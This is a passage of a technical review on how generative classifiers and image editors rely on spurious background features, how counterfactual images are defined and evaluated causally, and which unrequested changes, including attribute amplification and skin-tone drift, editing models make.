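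Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, with separate means and a shared spread. When the features vary independently within each class, each feature's weight is the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class.

For the core feature, the means are +1 and −1 and the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225:

w_core = 2 / 0.0225 = 88.9

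For the incidental feature, the mean in class +1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the means differ by 1.6. The variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36:

w_incidental = 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4

The ratio of the weights is 0.05, so the classifier correctly labels an exception, a member of class +1 whose incidental feature is −1, whenever its core feature is above 0.05. Values below that are more than six standard deviations from the mean, so in practice the classifier never mislabels these exceptions.

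If the standard deviation of the core feature rises to 0.6, as it might if many of the animals were small, blurred or half hidden, the core weight falls to 2/0.36 = 5.6 and the ratio rises to 0.8. The classifier then gets an exceptional case right only when the core feature is above 0.8, so it fails in 37% of exceptional cases. A rule that ignored the incidental feature would fail in 5% of cases, whether typical or exceptional. Using the incidental feature still raises overall accuracy from 95.2% to 96.2%, because 90% of cases are typical.

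Some of this error comes from fitting a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values. An exact model would halve the incidental feature's weight, to log 9 = 2.2, but would still misclassify 16% of the exceptions. So even a perfect generative classifier uses the background when the animal is hard to make out.

Li and colleagues compared discriminant analysis with logistic regression, a simple model of p(y|x), in the full example with the noise features. When the core feature was reliable, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the incidental feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both typical and exceptional cases. They conclude that generative classifiers favour whichever features agree with the class most consistently, which helps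 only if those are the core features.

### When the incidental feature wins

In some data the incidental feature predicts the label more consistently than the intended one. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used handwritten digits labelled by whether they were below five, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each digit was red or green, and its colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour is therefore 9-to-1 evidence for its class and the digit only 3-to-1 evidence, so an exact generative classifier would follow the colour whenever the two conflict.

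The trained models did much the same. A classifier combined with a variational autoencoder was 89.0% accurate on data like the training set, but only 13.2% accurate when colour mostly pointed to the wrong label. An ordinary classifier scored 87.8% and 17.8% on the same two tests. Yang and colleagues report that models of p(x|y) did as badly. They then made the autoencoder store most of the colour information in one part of its internal code and trained a new classifier on the rest. It reached 72.4% on the altered data, close to the 75% maximum possible from the digit alone. So the generative model had recorded the digit well, even though the first classifier barely used it.

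Large text-to-image models can also rely heavily on backgrounds. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder, using pictures from 20 ImageNet classes in which the object stays the same and the background changes.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
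| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

A conflicting texture lowered Stable Diffusion's score by 19 points and CLIP's by 7. A background generated to suit the class name also helped Stable Diffusion more than CLIP. Stable Diffusion's low score without a background is harder to interpret, because an object on a blank surface is an unusual picture under any prompt, and that matters more for a model of whole pictures. The same trends appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and training objective.

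Fathi and colleagues blame the way the method adds up the error over every pixel. Suppose an animal fills 20% of a picture. The correct prompt lowers the error on the animal by 0.010 per pixel, and a wrong prompt that suits the background lowers the error on the background by only 0.003 per pixel. The method still picks the wrong prompt, because 0.8 × 0.003 = 0.0024 is more than 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.0020. An exact model of p(x|y) wouldn't have this problem. In the cow and camel pictures, grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1 however much of the picture it fills, because once part of the ground is clearly grass, more grass adds no new evidence.

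Their other experiments fit this explanation. In scenes with several objects, Stable Diffusion chose the correct caption 95% of the time when the wrong caption misnamed the largest object, but only 59% when it misnamed a smaller one. CLIP's accuracy fell less, from nearly 100% to 77%. Clark and Jaini had also noticed that Imagen often gave a shape the colour of the larger object in the picture.

Fathi and colleagues also show that most of the denoising error is in the background, even in ordinary pictures. This is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy, since error that is equally large under every prompt doesn't affect which class the model chooses.

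Noise may add to the problem. In the two-feature example with the reliable core feature, adding noise of strength σ to both features raises both variances by σ². With σ = 1, the ratio of the incidental feature's weight to the core feature's rises from 0.05 to 0.60, and with very heavy noise it approaches 0.8. The incidental feature therefore looks almost as useful as the core one in a noisy copy. For a perfect model, one particular weighting of the noise levels restores the right balance, but the weightings researchers use in practice don't necessarily do so.

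These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who found that generative classifiers beat ordinary classifiers trained on the same limited data. The comparison here is between Stable Diffusion and CLIP, which was trained on an enormous variety of pictures and handles changes of background better.

### Judging a picture and generating one

Whichever classifier does better, classifying a picture is a different task from generating one. A generator has to supply the background, while a classifier receives a picture that already has one and only has to compare how well each class explains the picture.

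In the two-feature example, when a faithful generator produces samples of class +1, the incidental feature has the value +1 in 90% of them, because that is how often the feature matches the class in the data. This holds whether the standard deviation of the core feature is 0.15 or 0.6. The discriminant model can also generate samples, by drawing from its fitted bell curves. In these samples, the incidental feature has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it has the same sign as the class in 91% of them. Yet the same model gives the feature almost no weight when it classifies. The exact model of the cow and camel pictures, described earlier, behaves the same way.

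So a high shape bias or worst-group accuracy doesn't mean that a model will leave the incidental feature out of the pictures it makes. Turning a camel into a cow is a generation task, and if the model redraws the background too, the new one will usually be grass.

Good classification doesn't even guarantee good pictures. Li and colleagues give a short proof. Take any generative classifier p(x|y) with equally common classes and mix it with an unrelated distribution q(x) that is the same for every class:

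p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

The added term is equal for all classes, so it changes neither the most probable class nor the accuracy. With λ = 0.01, however, 99% of the generated pictures come from q and are unrelated to the requested class. The CelebA experiment showed a milder mismatch, as the model already classified hair colour with 90% accuracy while its pictures still had obvious flaws.

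They also suggest looking at generated pictures to see what a classifier has learned. On CelebA, they generated pictures from the same starting noise at successive points in training, and the picture for "blond" eventually showed a man. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to link hair colour less strongly with gender, though one picture can't show how often the model would generate a blond man.

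## What counts as a counterfactual image, and why data alone cannot supply it

A counterfactual image is the image that would have resulted if one attribute had been different. It includes the consequences of that change and keeps everything else the same. A model asked to turn a camel into a cow can therefore draw a realistic cow and still fail, for instance by drawing an unrelated cow in a different place. Deciding what counts as a consequence requires causal assumptions, and we can't tell from photographs alone which assumptions are right.

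### Infer, change, recompute

The usual definition comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation. It uses a structural causal model, which describes each variable as a function of its direct causes and of other influences that the model doesn't list. For an image x this gives

x = g(ε, pa)

where pa stands for the listed causes (the "parents" of the image), such as the kind of animal and the background. The term ε covers everything else about this particular picture, such as the animal's pose and the light.

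*Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual. Abduction infers ε from the image and its attributes. Action sets the chosen attribute to a new value. Prediction recomputes whatever depends on that attribute, then generates the new image, x′ = g(ε, pa′), with the same ε. If several values of ε fit the original image, there are several possible counterfactuals, each with a probability.

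Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's bone density score is 130 − 0.5 × age + ε, where ε varies between patients. A 50-year-old with a score of 110 has ε = 5, because the formula without ε gives 105. With the same ε, this patient would score 130 − 40 + 5 = 95 at age 80. A fresh sample of an 80-year-old would have a new ε and score 90 on average, so it would describe a different patient. Counterfactual images also differ from minimal edits that flip a classifier's answer, because those edits may alter a few pixels without making anyone look older.

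### When keeping everything else is wrong

An editor that changed the patient's age but kept the bone density at 110 would give the wrong result, because ageing lowers bone density in this model. But changing the bone density should not change the patient's age.

Some attributes that correlate with age should stay the same too. Suppose most of the older patients in a dataset came from a hospital whose scanner produces brighter images. Age and brightness would then be confounded, meaning that they are correlated because of a common cause, here the hospital. Making a patient older should not brighten the scan. Age might correlate equally strongly with brightness and bone density, so an editor can't use the strength of a correlation to determine which attribute to change.

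*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) tested three ways of handling such links in chest X-rays. One model held all other attributes fixed, another updated them according to their correlations, and the third followed an assumed causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this graph, age causes pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and both reduce lung volume.

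When the researchers changed a patient's age, they checked whether the effusion in the new image fitted the new age. A predictor that estimated age from the effusion was wrong by 23.7 years on average for the model that held everything else fixed, and by 8.3 years for both the model that followed correlations and the causal model. When they changed the effusion, the age should have stayed the same. The model that followed correlations did worst on this test, with an average age error of 9.7 years, compared with 3.5 for the model that held everything else fixed and 3.8 for the causal model.

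These scores are calculated assuming the graph is correct, so they can't show that it is. In an experiment on coloured digits, where the true causes were known, Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in the causal model's graph. The causal model then did about as badly on each test as the worse of the other two models.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Nobody can photograph the same patient at the same moment at two ages, so researchers usually have no correct counterfactual for comparison. Monteiro and colleagues instead test properties that hold for counterfactuals in every causal model. They write the whole procedure as one function f(x, pa, pa′), which takes an image, its attributes and the new attributes. (Reversibility takes this form only if g is invertible, meaning that the image and its attributes determine ε.)

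- Composition: f(x, pa, pa) = x. Setting an attribute to the value it already has changes nothing.
- Effectiveness: Pa(f(x, pa, pa′)) = pa′, where Pa reads the true attributes from an image. The new image has the attributes requested.
- Reversibility: f(f(x, pa, pa′), pa′, pa) = x. Undoing the change restores the original.

They score composition and reversibility by measuring the pixel distance between the original and the result, so a lower score is better. For effectiveness, they use classifiers or other programs to measure the attributes.

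They tried this on coloured handwritten digits, with two deliberately bad methods for comparison. One returns its input unchanged. The other is a variational autoencoder without its encoder, the part that infers a code from the input, so it ignores the original digit and draws a new one with the requested attributes.

| Method | Composition error | Correct digit after a change of digit | Reversibility error |
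|---|---|---|---|
| Return the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Draw a new digit | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Full autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |

A model that returns its input unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility but almost never produces the requested digit. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point and concludes that the scores identify a best model only when one model scores best on all three. Repeating a test can also reveal more. After ten requests to change nothing, the full autoencoder's composition error rose from 5.98 to 17.36, nearly as high as the error from drawing a new digit.

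Researchers can also use effectiveness to detect unrequested changes, by checking the attributes that should have stayed the same. When digit and colour were independent in training, changing the digit with the full autoencoder left an average colour error of 1.3 percentage points. When each digit had its own typical colour, the error rose to 10.7. Resampling the training data to balance the colours reduced it only to 6.4, because many digit-colour combinations never occurred. When 1% of the digits had random colours, the same resampling reduced the error to 2.3. A few exceptions, like the 25 cows on sand, can therefore help a lot.

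The classifiers that check the attributes can also learn shortcuts. When Monteiro and colleagues trained them on the correlated data with 1% exceptions, the classifiers' digit accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. This hardly changed the ranking of the models, but a classifier that identified cows by grass would score a camel on grass as a failure. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes effectiveness as typically the hardest of the three to measure without bias.

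A method can also pass all three tests and still give the wrong counterfactual. If the animal were the only listed attribute, the translator described earlier would pass them even though it swaps grass and sand along with the animals.

*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) therefore also measures preservation, the share of the other factors that keep their values. The factors in its image benchmark, CANDLE, don't cause each other, so changing one should leave the others the same. A preservation score would wrongly favor leaving the patient's bone density unchanged.

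### Two explanations for the same photographs

The 1,000 cow and camel photographs could come from two different situations. In one, half were taken in a green region, where 95% of the animals are cows, and half in a desert, where 95% are camels. The region determines the background. If a particular cow on grass had been a camel, it would still have been in the green region, so the counterfactual image shows a camel on grass.

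Suppose instead that all the photographs come from a zoo with equal numbers of cows and camels. The keepers put 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. If that cow had been a camel, the keepers would probably have put it on sand, so the counterfactual shows a camel on sand.

Both situations produce the same numbers of each animal on grass and on sand. If the pictures are otherwise alike, we can't tell from them which situation produced them, even with a model that fits them perfectly. We also need to know how the animals came to be where they were.

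Even knowing that the photographs come from the zoo doesn't quite settle the answer, because the data fit at least two accounts of how the animals were placed. In one, the keepers get the rule backwards for 5% of the animals. A cow on grass is then one for which they followed the rule, so as a camel it would certainly have been on sand. In the other, 5% of the animals arrive when only grass is free, 5% when only sand is free, and the rest go where the rule says. Of every 95 cows on grass, 5 would then have been on grass even as camels, so the probability of sand is 90/95, or 94.7%.

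In general, the probability that a cow on grass would have been on sand as a camel lies between

max(0, 1 − P(grass | camel) / P(grass | cow)) and min(1, P(sand | camel) / P(grass | cow))

which here gives 94.7% to 100%. The lower limit corresponds to 450 of the 475 cows on grass, the same 450 backgrounds that an unpaired translator must change to match the camel set exactly. Such a translator can therefore be right if the photographs come from the zoo, but it is wrong for nearly all of them if they come from the two regions.

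### What Pan and Bareinboim prove

In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved that images and their labels, however many there are, almost never determine the distribution of counterfactual images. They also proved that adding the correct causal graph still isn't enough to determine it.

One reason is that the graph shows which attributes affect which, but not how each individual case would respond, as with the two stories about the keepers. Pan and Bareinboim use faces in which 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. They ask how likely a young man without grey hair would be to have it if he were old. Three models that fit the data give 40%, 25% and 0%. In the third, a common cause links age and hair colour, and ageing itself has no effect on hair colour. The correct graph, with an arrow from age to hair, rules out 0% but allows anything from 25%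 to 50%.

The other reason is that images contain features nobody has labelled. Suppose half of the young people and half of the old people smile. A model that makes people look older might leave their expressions alone, or it might turn every smile into a neutral face and every neutral face into a smile. Either way, half of each group still smiles, so the data can't rule out the swap. Unpaired translation allows unwanted swaps like this for the same reason.

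Pan and Bareinboim therefore offer a weaker guarantee. The user chooses a set of labelled features. An editor is "counterfactually consistent" for that set if it reproduces the distribution of images and labels, and if its probabilities for those features lie within the limits set by the data and the graph. They prove that any causal model that follows the correct graph and exactly fits the data meets this standard. For the grey hair, any probability from 25% to 50% is acceptable. The person's sex must stay the same, because age doesn't affect it.

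The guarantee covers nothing outside the chosen set, so the smile may still change. It also depends on a correct graph and an exact fit, but real training achieves only an approximate fit.

They built an editor on this principle and tested it on coloured digits, some with a blue bar at the top. In these data, larger digits tended to be red because of confounding, but a larger digit directly made the bar less likely. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore keep the red and remove the bar with a probability of at least 66%. Their editor met both conditions. A conditional autoencoder, which learned only correlations, often changed the colour. Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network kept the colour but never removed the bar.

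### Attribute amplification in chest X-rays

An image-editing model can change attributes that should stay the same according to its causal graph. *Mitigating Attribute Amplification in Counterfactual Image Generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) found this in a model trained on 62,336 chest X-rays. The graph contains age, sex, race and disease (pleural effusion), with the last three assumed to be independent of each other. When the model changed a healthy man's X-ray to a woman's, the new image could look healthier than the original. The researchers call this attribute amplification.

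The fault came from a training step meant to make the edits more effective. The model is a variational autoencoder from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023). After ordinary training, its output often didn't reflect the requested attribute, so its developers added a second round of training, which adjusts the generator until auxiliary classifiers assign the desired labels to the altered images with high probability.

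The labels are hard, meaning the disease is either present or absent. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the classifier gives the original image a 65% probability of disease. If someone changes only the patient's race, the disease label is still "present", and training pushes the probability from 65% towards 100%, so the effusion in the image gets worse. The generator is exaggerating an attribute the patient already has, which differs from grass appearing behind a cow because it doesn't require any correlation between race and disease in the data.

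Xia and colleagues kept hard labels for the attribute being changed and anything it affects. For the other attributes, they used the classifier's probabilities for the original image as soft labels. In the example, the target for disease becomes 65%, so training no longer rewards a more severe effusion.

They measured the results with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is chance). An unchanged attribute should have about the same AUC as in real images, and a higher AUC suggests that the generator has exaggerated it.

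| Attribute changed | Attribute measured | Real images | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Disease | 94.2% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Sex | Race | 93.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| Race | Disease | 94.2% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Disease | Race | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.8% |

The requested changes remained about as effective. For example, after a change of disease, the AUC for disease was 97.9% with hard labels and 98.1% with soft ones. Without the second round of training, it was 70.6%.

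Soft labels train the generator to keep a classifier's output steady, so a test that uses similar classifiers may overstate their benefit. In a more independent test, the researchers trained new classifiers only on images with altered sex and tested them on real images. The AUC for race was 75.4% with hard labels and 92.4% with soft ones, close to the 93.8% of a classifier trained on real images. For sex, the AUC was 79.6% with hard labels and 90.0% with soft ones, compared with 99.6% for a classifier trained on real images. Soft labels prevented most of the loss in race AUC, but the altered images still didn't show sex as real images do.

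### One guidance strength for every attribute

Diffusion models can amplify attributes without a separate classifier. To make a counterfactual, researchers first run denoising in reverse, conditioned on the original attributes, to find the noise that would produce the image. This noise takes the place of ε. They then change an attribute and denoise again from the same noise.

The result often shows too little of the requested change, so they add classifier-free guidance. With ε̂(c) as the model's estimate of the noise under condition c, the formula given earlier becomes

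ε̂(none) + w · [ε̂(all attributes) − ε̂(none)]

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guidance weight w strengthens every attribute in the condition. If someone adds a smile to a young man's face, the condition still includes "young" and "male", so guidance exaggerates those too, just as it can exaggerate the grass behind a cow.

Factored guidance divides the attributes into those the change should affect and those it shouldn't, and gives each group its own strength:

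ε̂(none) + w_aff · [ε̂(affected) − ε̂(none)] + w_inv · [ε̂(invariant) − ε̂(none)]

The affected group contains the changed attribute and its consequences in the causal graph. The formula assumes the two groups are independent once the noisy image is known. It needs no special training objective, but each denoising step takes three runs of the network instead of two.

The table shows the AUC for three attributes after the researchers changed whether people in photographs were smiling. They treated the attributes as independent. The last column is the average pixel error after they reversed the change.

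| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 86.5% | 96.9% | 78.6% | 0.113 |
| Ordinary, w = 3 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.263 |
| Factored, w_aff = 3, w_inv = 1.2 | 99.6% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 0.177 |

Ordinary guidance made youth and age much easier to recognise, although that change was not requested. The classifier's AUC for this attribute was 90.3% under ordinary guidance but only 82.8% on real photographs, which suggests exaggeration. Factored guidance avoided this and made the smile slightly more recognisable.

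On chest X-rays, the team measured both methods against a baseline of guidance at w = 1. When they changed the disease, ordinary guidance at w = 3 raised the AUC for disease by 17.8 points and the AUC for the other attributes by an average of 5.3. Factored guidance raised them by 18.8 and 0.6. When they changed sex, the AUC for the other attributes rose by an average of 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and 0.6 with factored guidance, while the effect on sex was almost the same.

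Factored guidance can also weaken attributes that should stay the same. When the team changed age with w_aff = 3, the AUC for sex fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. One likely reason is that men in this collection tend to be older (the correlation between "male" and "young" is −0.33). Strong guidance towards "old" also favours male faces, and a weight of 1.2 on the original sex may not be enough to counter it. The method stops guidance from exaggerating every attribute at once, but it doesn't remove correlations the model has learned. It also requires someone to know which attributes belong in which group.

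### Stronger edits lose more of the original

Guidance makes the requested change more reliably but preserves less of the rest of the picture. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by adding or removing glasses in photographs of faces. Without guidance, a classifier's F1 score for glasses, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.1%. With guidance at w = 3, it rose to 99.3%, but the reversal error also rose, from 0.084 to 0.297.

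An editor can also preserve an image well because it changes very little. On handwritten digits, an earlier diffusion method called DiffSCM had the lowest reversal error in the comparison, about half that of the new methods. But it produced the requested digit only 17% of the time, against more than 97% for the new methods, so in practice it was close to the method that returns its input unchanged.

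To keep more of the original, Rasal and colleagues added an encoder that summarises the picture in a code. The code stays fixed while the model denoises the altered version, so it can preserve features such as face shape. With w = 3, this method, which they call semantic abduction, reduced the reversal error for glasses from 0.297 to 0.222, but the F1 score fell from 99.3% to 97.7%. Amplification persisted in a later comparison by Xia and colleagues, where smile edits with semantic abduction and w = 3 raised the AUC for "male" by 3.0 points, as much as ordinary guidance did.

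Another version adjusts the model's "no condition" input at every denoising step to keep the guided process closer to the original picture. It preserved backgrounds and hairstyles better in the example images, but the researchers had to tune it separately for each picture.

In early experiments, changing a smile sometimes also removed a person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues attributed this to spurious correlations. They added labels for sex, lipstick, baldness and hats to the model's conditioning input and held them fixed during the edit. This gives the model information about which attributes to preserve, but only those that someone has thought to label.

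## What text-guided editors change without being asked

A user who asks an editor to "replace the cow with a camel" hasn't said what to do with the pasture the cow stands in. Whether the editor keeps the pasture depends on how it uses the original picture and what it learned in training.

### How the picture and the instruction enter the model

An ordinary text-to-image model can edit pictures. SDEdit, described earlier, adds noise to the picture and then removes the noise, guided by a new prompt. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses DDPM inversion, which keeps more of the original.

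In each denoising step, the model takes a noisy picture x_t and a prompt c, calculates a slightly cleaner picture m_t(x_t, c), and adds a little fresh noise. To prepare an edit, DDPM inversion makes a noisy copy x̂_t of the original at every noise level. It then stores the remainder that leads from each copy exactly to the next, under a prompt c₀ for the original:

r_t = x̂_{t−1} − m_t(x̂_t, c₀)

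The edit starts from the noisiest copy and uses the new prompt, with the stored remainders in place of fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = m_t(x_t, c) + r_t

Without guidance, the old prompt would return the original picture. Under a new prompt, the result differs from the stored copy by

x_{t−1} − x̂_{t−1} = m_t(x_t, c) − m_t(x̂_t, c₀)

The whole edit therefore comes from how the new prompt changes the model's estimates. If the model associates camels with sand, a prompt for a camel also shifts those estimates toward sand, and classifier-free guidance amplifies the shift.

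Newer editors take the picture and the instruction as separate inputs. In Qwen-Image-Edit, as described in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model handles the meaning, an autoencoder encodes the picture's appearance, and a diffusion transformer combines the two. Such editors learn what to preserve from before-and-after examples of edits. If the examples that added a camel usually added sand as well, the editor would learn to add sand too.

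A user could also tell the editor to keep the pasture, but nobody can list every attribute, and some, such as the animal's shadow, have to change.

### The chest drain that disappeared

Pérez-García and colleagues trained a text-to-image model on 487,680 chest X-rays. They used it to remove pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest, from images in the CANDID-PTX collection. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. Only 1% of the images in CANDID-PTX show a drain without a pneumothorax.

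An earlier method, LANCE, edits the whole picture to match a changed caption. With the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard description of a normal X-ray, it removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. The evidence is a set of example images, with no reported frequency. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it didn't include an instruction to keep the drain.

Another method, DiffEdit, uses the prompts to predict which area to change before editing the image. A test of DiffEdit used a more specific prompt that kept the description of the drain and replaced only the description of the pneumothorax, with "No pneumothorax". The predicted area still often included the drain, and its overlap with the hand-drawn outline of the pneumothorax had a Dice score of only 18%, where 100% is a perfect match.

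RadEdit instead takes two masks, which mark areas of the picture. The edit mask M_edit covers what must change (here the pneumothorax), and the keep mask M_keep covers what must stay (the drain). At each step, the method applies the prompt and strong guidance only inside the edit mask:

ε̂ = M_edit · ε̂(guided) + (1 − M_edit) · ε̂(none)

It uses this noise estimate to calculate the next picture, then restores the stored copy of the original inside the keep mask:

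x_{t−1} ← M_keep · x̂_{t−1} + (1 − M_keep) · x_{t−1}

Areas outside both masks can still change, but the prompt does not influence how. This lets the model blend the edit into its surroundings, whereas DiffEdit can leave visible edges.

The researchers used the edited X-rays to test other models under three kinds of dataset shift, which are differences between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. An acquisition shift is a difference in how or where the images were taken. In a manifestation shift, the condition appears with different visual signs, such as a drain without a pneumothorax. In a population shift, the patients differ, for example because more of them have pacemakers or fluid in the lungs.

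For each shift, they compared a model trained on narrow or biased data with one trained on more suitable data. The table's first two rows give accuracy and the rest give the Dice score for outlining the lungs, all in percent.

| Edit | Biased model, real images | Biased model, edited images | Comparison model, real images | Comparison model, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove signs of COVID-19, keep the hospital's markings | 99.1 | 5.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
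| Remove pneumothorax, keep the drain | 93.3 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Add fluid in the lungs (edema) | 97.4 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| Add a pacemaker | 97.4 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| Add consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or tissue) | 97.4 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 |

The biased COVID-19 classifier was trained on positive and negative cases from different sources. After the edit, it still classified nearly all of the 2,774 images as positive, as it would if it relied on the source's markings. The biased pneumothorax classifier did much the same when only the drain remained. RadEdit supplied 628 images for that test, while the real test set had only 16 cases of a drain without a pneumothorax.

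Poor edits could also cause such failures, but the comparison models scored much better on the same images, which suggests that most of the edits worked. There was still a drop from 93.7% to 81.7%. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute it to some remaining reliance on drains, but an incompletely removed pneumothorax would have the same effect.

RadEdit also preserved the outline of the lungs better than LANCE when adding edema. The comparison model's Dice score was 95.5% on the original images, 93.9% after RadEdit and 80.1% after LANCE with the same kind of inversion. Without masks, LANCE had moved or reshaped the lungs, so the original outlines no longer fitted.

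A mask can prevent unrequested changes to an attribute only if someone knows that the attribute is at risk and it occupies different pixels from the one being edited. For example, a mask cannot protect hairstyle during an edit to hair colour, because both occupy the same pixels.

### Haircuts that change the colour of the hair

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors on 1,066 photographs of celebrities. They wrote 140 instructions, in 35 sequences of four, from a collection of 169 attributes such as "crimson red hair" and "straw panama hat". The editors applied each instruction to the result of the previous one. The study covers about 200,000 edit sequences and roughly a million images.

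After every edit, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded attributes under eight headings: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hats, glasses and head position. The headings contained 35 categories in total. If the instruction was to make the hair red and the beard entry also changed from "clean shaven" to "stubble", that counted as an overedit.

The researchers collected these counts in an "overediting matrix", in which each row is a requested category and each column is a category that appeared without being requested. The stubble example adds one to the cell in the "red hair" row and the "stubble" column. A high count means that the same unrequested change often accompanies the same request, which a single overall score can't show.

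On CelebA, one of the two photo collections, four of the six editors made between 14 and 22 overedits per 100 instructions, with Nano Banana making the fewest. Flux-Dev made 64, but its developers had optimised it for generating pictures rather than editing them. SeedEdit 3.0 was tested only on the other collection, CelebSET, where it made 18 per 100.

Hair edits produced the most common patterns. Requests for a bob cut often also made the hair straight or brown, and requests for mutton chops often added a handlebar moustache. Nair and colleagues attribute such patterns to spurious correlations in the training data. This is plausible, but they didn't examine that data. The bob cut appears in only two of the 35 sequences, and in one of them the editor had already received requests for pin-straight and lavender hair, so the hair could have turned brown because the editor failed to keep the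 lavender.

Most editors made more overedits on men than on women, and more on old faces than on young ones. Dark-skinned men usually had the most. For hair edits on CelebSET, Nano Banana made 32 overedits per 100 instructions on dark-skinned men and 15 on the next-worst group, dark-skinned women. Qwen-Edit made 50 on dark-skinned men and 29 on the next-worst group, light-skinned women. One exception was Nano Banana's edits to hats and glasses, which went wrong most often for dark-skinned women.

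The CelebSET comparison uses 95 photographs of 16 dark-skinned men, so a few unusual faces could affect it. Two of the eight headings concern facial hair, which gives an editor more to alter on a man's face and may explain part of the gap between men and women.

### Portraits with lighter skin

Seo and colleagues edited 84 portraits, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They applied 20 prompts to each portrait with three open-weight editors (ones anyone can download and run), producing 5,040 pictures. The prompts asked for a role or situation, such as a senior executive or a wheelchair user, without mentioning race, skin tone or gender.

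Two vision-language models separately scored two faults that a single quality score would combine. "Soft erasure" means that the requested edit barely happens, with a success score of 1 or 2 out of 5. "Stereotype replacement" means that the person's apparent race or gender shifts, with a score of at least 3 on a scale where 1 is no change.

| Editor | Edit barely happened | Apparent race changed |
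|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 6.2% | 13.4% |
| Step1X-Edit | 21.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.0% | 9.2% |

Step1X-Edit changed people's race least often, perhaps partly because it changed everything less. But Qwen-Image-Edit changed race almost as rarely while carrying out far more of the requested edits, so an editor can follow instructions and still preserve a face.

The automatic judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. Seo and colleagues describe this as a drift towards lighter or more White-presenting faces, but don't claim to know whether the training data or another part of the system causes it.

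Three people then rated each of 500 of these pictures. Their ratings also showed significant differences in skin tone change between racial groups, but roughly a third as much lightening overall as the automatic judges' ratings. On a scale where 3 means no change, the human averages for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, and the automatic judges' averages were 3.46 to 3.64. The racial disparity is therefore better supported than the claim that most edits noticeably lighten the skin.

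In a further test with 50 occupation prompts, 84% to 86% of outputs from two of the editors fitted the gender stereotype. This is weaker evidence of an unrequested change, because many of the prompts contain "he" or "she" and the editors may have followed the pronoun.

Seo and colleagues also tried asking for the person's appearance to stay the same. They had a vision-language model describe features of each original face, such as skin tone, nose and hair, and put this description before the instruction. For FLUX.2-dev, they report that the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

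Those reductions can't all be right. They average 0.87 points over the seven groups, which were about equally common. But FLUX.2-dev's average score was 1.62 before the descriptions were added, on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because human raters also saw less change with the added descriptions.

The descriptions also lowered edit success by an average of 0.43 points out of 5, the same trade-off as with counterfactual images.

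### The strongest commercial editors

Commercial editors preserve pictures better than most open models do, but they still make unrequested changes. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) tested some of the newest in November 2026: GPT Image 2.6 in two versions, Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX 3. The editors had to preview a jaw and neck facelift or a nose operation on synthetic faces. Every prompt forbade skin smoothing, wrinkle removal and changes to the person's identity.

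He measured the average colour difference between the original and the edit, both in the requested area (ΔE_target) and in a part of the upper face that should have stayed the same (ΔE_off). The localisation score is

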